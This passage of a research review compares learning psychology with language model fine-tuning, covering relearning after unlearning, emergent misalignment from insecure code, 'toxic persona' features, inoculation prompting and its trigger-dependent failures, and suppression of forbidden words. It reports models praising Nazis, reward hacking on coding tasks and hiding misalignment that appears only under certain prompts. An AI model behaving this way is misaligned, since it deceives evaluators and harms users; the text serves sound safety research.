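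Plantinga and colleagues found more complete forgetting in speech-recognition models that they trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate adoption. After a German model had switched to French, its accuracy on German was 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% it would get by ignoring the sound. But when training returned to German, the model reached a set level of accuracy in 14% fewer steps than a French-only model and 13% fewer than a model that had started with English. Replacing its earliest layers with those of a French-only model removed much of the advantage.

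Psychology's prediction of savings has therefore held up well in experiments with good controls. This doesn't show that models remember as people do, because any network that learns by small changes to its weights will often remain closer to an old solution than a network that never found it.

Old knowledge can also return without retraining on it, which resembles spontaneous recovery in animals. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a network facts about invented people and then fine-tuned it only on facts about new people. When the new answers all came from one part of the range of possible answers, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly eroded.

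The cause is a shift that old and new facts share. All the facts have similar internal representations, so the first updates push all of them toward the new answers, and old facts with other answers become inaccessible. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes, and further training removes it because of normalization, a standard component that keeps the representations at a fixed size. Subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse. An animal researcher could have predicted the recovery but misidentified its cause. Bouton treats the passage of time as the trigger for spontaneous recovery, but in these networks the timing depended on how quickly they learned the new facts, not on the number of training steps.

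### Does more training make a relapse slower?

In the artificial grammar, the longer fine-tuning had lasted, the longer relearning took, at every level. This agrees with the prediction about longer extinction, but the Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't include the mechanism responsible. Under that rule, extinction stops at a strength of zero, so relearning can never take longer than first learning. In a language model, a token's probability can keep shrinking almost without limit. In Luo and colleagues' networks, relearning time started to rise while the representations were still intact, because there was more and more suppression to undo.

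Other research appears to point the other way. Ji and others argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that models are elastic, meaning that fine-tuning moves a model away from what it learned in pretraining, but further training can make it spring back. In their experiments, it was easier to train a model back toward an earlier stage of its fine-tuning than forward to a later one. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a second finding by Ji and others, which they call rebound. Models that had trained on more examples of good behavior did better at first, but deteriorated faster when they later trained on bad examples. Ji and others attribute both effects to the amount of data, since pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning.

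These findings may not conflict, because a faster fall does not necessarily lead to an earlier relapse. For example, a model that starts at 90% good behavior and loses 10 points per step falls twice as fast as one that starts at 60% and loses 5, but it takes four steps to reach 50%, while the other takes two. Luo and colleagues measured the time to reach a fixed level, whereas rebound concerns the speed of the fall. The prediction that "longer extinction makes return slower" could refer to either measure, so a supporter of the analogy could count either result as a success.

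### Reminders: wording matters more than topic

Hu and others (2025) described "jogging the memory" of models after unlearning. They made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, and the model reproduced the passage. Researchers call this benign relearning because the new training data do not contain what the model was supposed to forget. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found benign relearning in most of the unlearned models it tested.

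A later benchmark study concluded that training on data closer in topic to the removed material brings back more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the benchmark's datasets differed in size, so some gave the model more updates than others. The benchmark also measured recovery at a single point, although recovery rises and falls during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of updates and compared the highest recovery for each, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text brought back about as much as the descriptions did.

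Their main experiment used a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers made it unlearn ten of these authors and tested whether it could still give their full names when asked who was born in a given place on a given date. They then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets. The first contained other questions about the same ten authors, often with their names. The second asked for the full names of different authors, using the same wording as the test. With all three unlearning methods, the second dataset brought back more of the forgotten names. In one comparison, the first dataset brought back none, while the second restored names after only a few updates.

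This happened because unlearning mostly suppressed the stock opening of the answer ("The full name of the author born in ... is") and affected the name much less. Given that opening, the model still produced the right name about 90% of the time. Training on similar sentences restored the opening, and the model then produced the name again. When the researchers varied the wording of the questions before unlearning, the model lost the names themselves, and after enough unlearning the same training no longer restored them.

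These results count against the reminder prediction, which says that shared meaning should matter most. Training on the related topic brought back little of what the model had forgotten, while training on sentences with the same pattern about unrelated people brought back a great deal. A turn of phrase can also remind people of things, but an analogy that allows both kinds of reminder does not predict which will work better. The mathematics of training does predict this, because in the unlearned model, sentences of the same form produced weight updates in much the same direction as the forgotten sentences did.

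Topic may still matter in other settings. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of how text on a related topic can revive knowledge it doesn't contain. The invented authors may also be a special case, because the model learned about them in fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that in unlearning, models that handle both images and text lose knowledge from fine-tuning much faster than knowledge from pretraining. But Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern with Harry Potter, which their model knew from pretraining. Trivia questions about other fictional worlds brought back a lot, even though an essay that contained answers to five of the ten test questions brought back little.

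Yoon and colleagues also compared unlearning with training that teaches a model to refuse or to say that it does not know. The refusal-style training suppressed the authors' names sooner, but nearly all of them returned after a few training steps on similar sentences. The unlearned models recovered fewer names. This result fits Bouton's idea that extinction adds a new response and leaves the old one in place. It also fits the simpler explanation that training a model to give one particular reply does little to change whatever else it has stored.

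### Is it a relapse at all?

A behavior can increase after fine-tuning even in a model that was never trained against it. To know whether a treated model has relapsed, researchers therefore need to compare it with an untreated model given the same later training.

Models often change a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one, for instance with "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without the hint. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied four versions of this training to two models, Gemma and Llama, and then fine-tuned every model for 125 steps on harmless instructions.

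Neither Gemma nor Llama clearly relapsed after the harmless fine-tuning, once changes in the untreated models were taken into account. In one version, Gemma followed wrong hints on 49.0% of the questions it could otherwise answer before treatment and 24.1% after. The fine-tuning then raised this to 33.0%, undoing about 36% of the improvement. But the untreated Gemma also got worse, from 49.0% to 58.9%, a rise of 9.9 percentage points compared with the treated model's 8.9. Subtracting the untreated model's change left a relapse close enough to zero to be noise in all four Gemma versions. In Llama, the largest remaining relapse was about 16% of the improvement, and its margin of error included zero.

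Gupta and colleagues wrote down three predictions about relapse before running these tests, and two failed. They expected every version to lose at least a quarter of its improvement in Gemma, but one lost only 19%. They also expected that version to relapse less than two others in Llama, and it did not. They correctly predicted that those two would lose more than a quarter of their improvement in Llama, but that prediction was for the raw loss, without subtracting the untreated model's change.

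The subtraction was not part of the original plan, and the conclusion depends partly on whether the rise is measured in percentage points or odds. With the most effective version for Gemma, the rate rose from 9.1% to 19.9%. That is about the same rise in percentage points as in the untreated model, but about twice the rise in odds. Some versions also lost more than the untreated model on kinds of hint that were not in their training. So there may be some real relapse, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

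### Removing knowledge or never teaching it

If later training mostly hides knowledge, leaving the knowledge out of pretraining should work better. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares the two approaches by training the resulting models on the missing material. An unlearned model was back at the level of an ordinary model within 50 steps, while a model pretrained on strictly filtered data took 350. The filtered model had seen little or none of the material before, so it also serves as a control for savings. Compared with it, the unlearned model saved at least 86% of the steps, far more than the 14% and 18% saved in the experiments on speech and invented facts, possibly because the models in those experiments had gone on to learn other things, which partly overwrote the old material.

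*DETER* (2026) describes combining filtering with training against some of the filtered documents during pretraining. This more than doubled models' resistance to learning the material later, compared with either filtering alone or unlearning afterwards. Savings gives no reason to expect this, because it compares people who once learned something with people who never did, and the second group should be the slowest. The same effect may appear on a small scale at the lowest level of Luo and colleagues' grammar, where a network that had trained against a pattern took longer to learn it than one that had never seen it.

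## Character and permission: why bad behavior spreads and how context limits it

Training can also produce bad behavior that never appeared in the training data. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws the users had not asked for and were not told about. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

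People commonly assume that a programmer who secretly sabotages customers' code is probably untrustworthy in other ways. This intuition may explain why bad behavior spreads. It also suggests a way to limit the spread, because a programmer who writes flawed code at a customer's request has shown only a willingness to follow instructions.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and others asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and used another model to judge the answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, and 65% when the questions were worded like a programming task.

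The experiment had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the requests, so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control is more informative because it changed only the requests, which shows that insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment and that its effect depended on what the user had asked for.

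The percentages are rough because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the questions and the cutoff. Some experimenters count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100, and others use a cutoff of 50. Two models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in quite different ways.

Nobody seems to have predicted emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes the discovery as accidental, and Turner and others (2025) reported that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. Anyone could have applied the intuition about the dishonest programmer beforehand, but researchers did so only after the discovery.

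### Features that control the behavior

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct and incorrect answers to them. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on the incorrect answers but not the correct ones. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

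Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by using rewards to train a model that writes out its reasoning. The model received only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a sample reply. The researchers took this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to reach, perhaps because the model already represents it. After this training, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

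To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal representations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. They tested each by steering, which means adding the feature to the model's representations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Ten features had a strong effect both when added and when subtracted. Adding the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned copies behave much better. Marks and colleagues note that the same feature is active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters.

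In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

Chen and others (2025) developed a simpler method for finding such features, which they call persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is a difference between two averages:

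v = (average representation with the trait) − (average representation without it)

Adding a multiple of the vector v strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Chen and others found such vectors for evil, flattery and making things up. According to Marks and colleagues, training data, instructions and examples in the context all shift a model along the same vectors. This matters for the remedy because a prompt can have partly the same effect as a weight change.

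Steering is good evidence that these features can cause misalignment, because the experimenters changed them directly, but it is weaker evidence that they explain every case. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on minor properties of the data and finds little evidence of a stable internal signature. In its experiments, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned once the replies were matched for length. Before that, a few good examples had seemed to cure a misaligned model for good.

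### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues explain these results with the persona selection model. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films. Fine-tuning then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which talks to users. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would reply that way to the request. They expect training on the example to make the Assistant more like that character.

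The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

odds after the reply = odds before × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | helpful)

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 99. Without being asked, a malicious character would put a security flaw into half of its programs, and a helpful one into 1%. The malicious character is 50 times as likely to write a flawed program, so seeing one raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 34%. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters might comply 90% of the time, so the flawed program is not evidence of malice and the probability stays at 1%. These numbers are invented, and gradient descent does not perform this calculation, but the example shows why, on this account, the request should matter so much.

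Marks and colleagues give the example that a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Marks and colleagues cite no study for this, so the human side of the analogy rests on common sense and is much less firmly established than renewal or savings.

Some of their evidence does not involve malice. For example, a model trained to use archaic bird names also said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. A nineteenth-century character would do both. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Tice and others (2026) found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the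 pretraining data made the eventual assistant behave worse, while descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

Assistants also describe themselves in ways developers have no reason to train. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Lu and others (2025) found a direction inside several models that separates the Assistant from other characters and places it near helpful professionals. The same direction exists in versions of these models that have only been pretrained. But Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones, which would make their own view look better supported than it is.

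Most of this is explanation after the fact, since the persona selection model appeared in February 2026, a year after emergent misalignment. It is also hard to refute. *Position* (2026) reports that after a language model was trained on odd aesthetic preferences that involved no malice, 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned, slightly more than the 4.0% others had found after training on malicious code. One could explain this by saying that strange tastes suggest a strange or hostile character, but if almost any unusual data can suggest a bad character, the persona selection model rules out very little. The researchers who proposed it do not claim that it is complete. They also apply it to expressions of emotion, and they discuss mistakes that no person would make.

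### Inoculation prompting

If a request changes what a model learns from a reply, as this account holds, developers should be able to limit the damage from bad training data by rewriting the requests. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in two October 2025 papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. In this method, developers add a request for the unwanted behavior, or a description of it, to the training prompts, then leave out this addition when people use the model.

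Tan and colleagues first tried a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer math problems in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and the model then did the same for unrelated questions. In a second run, they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt. When tested without that instruction, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. When the training prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

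They then added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking (getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task), and unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The sentence greatly reduced misalignment in all three. The models still learned what each dataset directly taught, so a model trained on insecure code wrote it even when prompted without the sentence.

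Tan and colleagues also tested whether adding any text at all would protect the model. An instruction that described the assistant as writing code with subtle errors did, but a very similar one that mentioned code without mentioning errors did not.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. They expected that the prompts that best elicited the unwanted behavior before training would also protect best, and measured the correlation between the two:

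| Training task | Unwanted behavior | Inoculation prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Code that passes only the test shown | Asks for code that works only on that test | 0.57 |
| Greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Says to behave as if the user's answer is correct | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Higher scores for reviews that mention ambiance | Says that such reviews are more positive | 0.90 |
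| Replying to Reddit posts | Harassment | Asks for a mean and disrespectful reply | 0.69 |

The expectation was broadly right, although the correlations include some neutral and unrelated prompts. These neither elicited the behavior nor protected against it, so they probably strengthened the correlations. The programming figure comes from a model called Mixtral. In Qwen 2, no prompt elicited any cheating before training, so the rule could not identify the best one, but the prompts still protected. With two of the four, Qwen 2 became better at writing correct programs than it had been before training, although every program in its training data cheated.

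### Permission or prediction?

Inoculation has two possible explanations. The permission reading, which follows Marks and colleagues, is that the prompt changes what the act implies about the Assistant's character. The prediction reading is that the prompt already makes the act likely, so the model has little error to learn from. If a prompt raises the probability of a flawed line of code from 0.01 to 0.5, the error on that line falls from 4.6 to 0.7, regardless of what the line implies about anyone's character.

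Tan and colleagues favor something close to the prediction reading. They suggest that inoculated data are less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar result for training by reward. Let A be the amount by which the prompt raises the log-probability of a reply:

A = log P(reply | with the prompt) − log P(reply | without it)

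The reward left to learn is the original reward minus a multiple of A. The prompt already accounts for the subtracted part, so training does not need to attribute that part to the unwanted trait.

Wichers and colleagues give a simple formula for the final result. Let T be the strength of a trait in the training replies and P its strength when the prompt elicits it from the untrained model. After training with the prompt, the trait in ordinary use changes by

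k(T − P)

where k measures how well learning carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose a trait scores 80 in the training replies and k is 0.9. A prompt that already elicits a score of 70 leaves an increase of only 9 in ordinary use, while one that elicits 20 leaves an increase of 54.

This formula has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with T as the outcome and P as the prediction. The inoculation prompt corresponds to the noise in blocking, and the model's default behavior corresponds to the light. This comparison is an inference from the formulas, and neither paper on inoculation prompting makes it. It is inexact because the Rescorla–Wagner rule describes a single step of learning, whereas Wichers and colleagues describe the end of training and assume the model has by then matched the training replies.

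The two readings differ on whether a prompt that asks for one trait should also keep a model from learning another. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both empathetic and playful, with a prompt that asked for playfulness. The prompt kept the model from becoming either playful or empathetic. The prediction reading explains the effect on empathy, because asking for playful replies already made them more empathetic, so the model had less empathy left to learn. Permission doesn't explain it, since being allowed to be playful gives a model no reason not to learn empathy.

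The formula also implies that the change is negative when P is higher than T, as in extinction under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Wichers and colleagues found one such case, which the permission reading gives no reason to expect. A request for brief replies made the untrained model's replies shorter than the training replies. After training with that request, the model's ordinary replies were longer than before.

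A third piece of evidence comes from prompts that describe everything the data teach. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* points out that with such a prompt, the error can hardly fall during training, so the model learns very little. In a programming experiment, a prompt like this also stopped the model from learning the skill the experimenters wanted. If permission were what mattered, the prompt should have stopped only the bad character from developing, and the model should still have learned the skill.

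Other results fit the prediction explanation less well. The "malicious, evil" prompt stopped the spread of bad behavior, but the model still learned to write insecure code, so plenty of prediction error must have remained. The prompt may lead the model to expect harm in general but not the particular flaws in each program. Some prompts also protect against the spread without eliciting bad behavior, as in Qwen 2. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that prompts used against emergent misalignment often failed to elicit it before training, perhaps because the model refused. However, these tests counted complete bad replies, and a prompt could make such a reply a thousand times more likely and still leave it too rare to show up. A direct test would measure the probability of the training replies with and without the prompt.

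The "malicious, evil" prompt is also hard for the permission reading to explain, because it neither permits the flawed code nor gives an innocent reason for it. If anything, the flawed code confirms the prompt's description. A supporter can reply that the prompt assigns a role, as a school play does, and that playing a role isn't evidence of the actor's own character. But then any context that makes an act expected also excuses it, which leaves little difference between the permission and prediction readings. Where they still differ, the evidence mostly favors prediction.

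### Behavior tied to the training prompt

Neither reading fully explains what happens when the model later sees a prompt similar to the inoculation prompt. A model can learn a behavior but show it mainly when its input contains some pattern from training, such as a fixed instruction. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* calls this conditionalization. If it occurs, testing the model without the instruction will make it look better behaved than it is.

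Dubiński and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They used a dataset that included 90 questions with answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. When asked their name, GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset answered Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, seven of them gave that answer at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Many also gave the answer after the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the rates varied considerably between models.

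They found the same problem in models inoculated against insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. Some benign instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought back misaligned answers. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers under the same instructions.

The permission reading would not predict this, since an instruction to avoid unexpected characters is the opposite of permission. The simplest form of the prediction reading also fails, because the models had clearly learned a great deal. The roleplay prompt does not predict Hitler in particular, so most of the prediction error remained at the start of training. The model could reduce that error by linking the prompt to the behavior, which left less error to change its default behavior, much as two new signals share the learning in Kamin's control group. This is again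 an inference, but it can be tested. If it is right, an irrelevant prompt should also give some protection when it appears in every training example.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes seven setups adapted from the two inoculation papers. In most of them, irrelevant sentences, such as one saying that honey never spoils, reduced at least some of the traits that the data taught. In a few experiments, these sentences worked about as well as real inoculation prompts. When the experimenters reworded an inoculation prompt thousands of times, leaving no fixed pattern, the models usually recovered the wanted traits, but often the unwanted ones too.

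These experiments used fairly small models with one training run per condition. The effect was also not universal, since irrelevant prompts did not suppress Spanish or capital letters. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, unrelated instructions did much worse than inoculation prompts. The post concludes that when inoculation works well, most of the effect is genuine. But an experiment can separate the two effects only if a neutral control prompt appears in every example, as the inoculation prompt does.

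Conditionalization also changes how to interpret the original control experiment. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and added a similar request to the test questions. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o's rate was 0.3%. So the teaching requests in the training data did not always prevent models from learning broad misalignment, and in GPT-4.1 they partly restricted where it appeared.

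Other remedies have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 good examples, after which GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on ordinary questions. When they asked for answers in the format of a computer program, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of answers. After training on a dataset in which one recipe in five was for poisonous fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

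It is hard to guess which prompts will bring a behavior back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the riskiest prompts put the model into internal states like those it had during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behavior's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviors in one family of models, so it does not show that the internal state causes the return. But a developer could use the measure to choose which prompts to test.

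Researchers have also tried to narrow the link between prompt and behavior. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get a mix of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation prompt, so that the model also sees good behavior after similar wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token with no ordinary meaning, so it should not turn up by accident. But prompts that negated the token or replaced it with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behavior.

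### Inoculation under reinforcement learning

The experiments so far mostly trained models to copy sample replies, often from another model. MacDiarmid and others (2025) at Anthropic tested inoculation in reinforcement learning (fine-tuning by reward), using models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become more broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

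The result is impressive, but it does not rule out conditionalization, because MacDiarmid and others tested the models without the training prompt. They found a similar problem with another remedy, ordinary safety training on conversations. This training removed the misalignment from tests that resembled conversations, but as much as 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks on its own.

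Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation may work better in reinforcement learning because the model writes its replies with the inoculation prompt in its context, so those replies are already fairly likely and there is less to learn. To test part of this idea, they trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, the inoculation prompt later led to misaligned replies 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Slightly altered prompts no longer had any effect.

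They also trained two other models on answers that ranged from likely to unlikely for each model. The less likely the answers, and so the larger the error, the more misaligned the models later became under prompts like the one used in training. This is some of the most direct evidence for the prediction reading because it relates the size of the error to the amount of unwanted learning. The permission was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

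Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. In the model DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning and 3.1% when the training answers included it. The reasoning often gave an innocent explanation, for instance that the user wanted a wrong answer, which could support the permission reading. But these explanations can't account for most of the improvement, because the rate was already down to 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the final answers. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

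### Wording and compliance

Small changes in wording can determine whether inoculation works. In the task on greatest common divisors, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected the model from agreeing with wrong answers, while the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" did much less. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning malice worked better than prompts mentioning only evil. Neither reading predicts these differences, nor does the comparison with a school play. A developer must also know what behavior to expect before writing a prompt against it. Wichers and colleagues saw signs that protection weakens with longer training, possibly because the model stops interpreting the prompt as it did at first.

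Inoculation can also make a model more willing to misbehave on request. Wichers and colleagues found this in two of the six models they tested. One of them, Qwen 2.5, cheated more on programming tasks when told to and complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests. Two other models trained to cheat became slightly less likely to comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues compare an inoculated model to a child who plays a bully. The child learns to act and may become willing to play other roles, which could explain the increase but not why only some models showed it.

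## Suppression: forbidden words, thoughts and emotions

In inoculation prompting, developers ask a model for behavior they don't want. Usually they forbid it instead. They may instruct a model not to mention a certain word, or fine-tune it to say that it has no feelings. Two well-known findings about people suggest that both approaches could backfire.

### What suppression does to people

In 1987, Daniel Wegner and others asked people to say whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. They rang it repeatedly, and when Wegner then told them to think about white bears, they did so more often than people who had been allowed to from the start. Psychologists call this increase rebound.

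Wegner's explanation, ironic process theory, is that suppression involves two mental processes. One is a deliberate search for something else to think about. The other is an automatic check for whether the forbidden thought has returned, and this check keeps the thought active. The search takes much more effort than the check, so suppression should fail most often in people who are busy with something else.

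There is fairly good evidence that suppressing a thought can make it more frequent. A 2020 meta-analysis by Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis found that thoughts rebounded after suppression, whether or not people had been doing another task at the same time. During suppression, the thought became more frequent only in people who had another task. But practice may change the outcome. Mamat and Anderson (2023) trained 120 people for three days to block particular thoughts. Some blocked thoughts about their fears, and others blocked neutral thoughts for comparison. The blocked fears became less vivid and less distressing.

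James Gross and Robert Levenson (1993) showed people a disgusting film and asked some of them to hide their reactions. Those who did showed less disgust than the others but reported feeling just as much. *A Latent Oscillator Measurement Model to Simulate Emotional-Expression Score Dynamics in Video* (2026) cites this result as a reason to model an emotion separately from its expression. But in a 1997 follow-up, people who hid their reactions to an amusing film reported feeling less amused, so the finding is better supported for unpleasant feelings.

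In Wegner's and Gross's experiments, people followed an instruction for a few minutes. The closest counterpart for a language model is an instruction in its context. Using these experiments to predict the effects of fine-tuning also requires assuming that changing a model's weights is like telling someone to hide a feeling.

### Telling a model not to mention something

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for ironic rebound in nine open models. One of their 5,000 prompts asks for a text about farm animals, forbids any mention of sheep, and continues with a remark about cows and pigs. This filler, which could be up to 1,024 tokens long, stood in for the task that keeps a person busy. The researchers then computed how probable the forbidden word was as the next token:

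rebound = log₂ P(word after this filler) − average log₂ P(word after the longest fillers)

A rebound of 3, for example, means that "sheep" is eight times as likely as after the longest fillers. Most of the models showed clear rebound, although GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest, showed little or none.

This comparison can't show that the prohibition made the word more likely. Models tend to repeat words they have just read, and the instruction contains the word "sheep". An instruction to include sheep could have produced the same pattern. The experiment's neutral prompts don't rule this out, because they left out the whole instruction, including the word. The experiment also needed a prompt that contained the word without forbidding it.

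The effect of the filler also fits recency better than ironic process theory. Mann and colleagues conclude that longer fillers intensify rebound, but in eight of the nine models rebound had dropped to half its peak within the shortest quarter of filler lengths. Fillers on the same topic as the forbidden word produced the strongest rebound, as expected, since a passage about cows and pigs makes "sheep" more likely anyway.

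They also switched off the attention heads of one model, Llama 3 8B, one at a time. (An attention head is a part of an attention layer that selects information from the context.) About 27% of the heads made forbidden words more likely, and 30% made them less likely. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. This helps to locate the effect, but heads that copy recent words would produce much the same results as heads that check for forbidden ones.

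Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, included the missing control. They gave Llama 3.1 8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment" with one of five endings:

| Added instruction | Replies that named the concept |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Include a white bear | 48.3% |
| Do not mention a white bear | 0% |
| Do not allude to a large white arctic mammal | 0% |
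| Do not mention flowers | 12.3% |

The prohibition seems to have worked. The zeros are uncertain evidence of this, because the researchers' analyses of suppression excluded replies that named the forbidden concept. But the researchers describe the instructions as effective, and rebound would have required a rate above 10%.

They also used a probe, a simple classifier that scores the concept's presence in the model's internal representations from 0 to 1. If suppression made a concept unusually active, a forbidden concept should score higher than a requested one. Overall, requested concepts scored highest, forbidden ones somewhat lower, and absent ones far lower. At one early layer, the forbidden concept scored slightly higher than the requested one (0.79 against 0.76, and 0.16 when absent). But these scores were averages over every token in the text, including the words "white bear" in the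 instruction. When the probe read only the last token, the effect of the prohibition was smaller and faded after the first few layers, while a requested concept remained easy to detect.

The score also rose when the instruction described the bear without naming it, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact word. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may have to keep a concept active to avoid it, much as Wegner proposed for people, though they accept that a probe cannot establish this. A simpler explanation is that the model has just read a description of a polar bear, which its attention layers can still use. The similarity to people therefore seems to come mostly from how attention handles the context.

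### How models process "not"

Models often fail to follow a negation, but this differs from rebound. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that eight models had answered correctly. A model would often still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52%. Some of these questions are odd, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. But the models were also more likely to repeat answers they were confident about.

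When a model does change its answer, some attention heads retrieve less information about Madrid, while others make cities in general more likely. Individual neurons then favor a particular city, such as Paris. These processes are weaker when the model repeats its original answer. In one head, attention to the words that point to the answer fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. Strengthening the neurons' response to negation changed about 41% of the failed answers.

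Yoon, Lim and colleagues contrast this with people, who, according to earlier research, first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. Knowing the original answer well should therefore help a person exclude it, whereas a strong answer is harder to suppress in a model. This contrast is based on those earlier experiments rather than on people's answers to the same questions. The researchers used their account of the mechanism to design a new kind of fine-tuning that makes larger corrections when the model is more confident in the original answer. After this training, one Gemma model changed its answer 97% of the time on the type of question used in training, up from 58%, and 85% of the time on other types, up from 47%.

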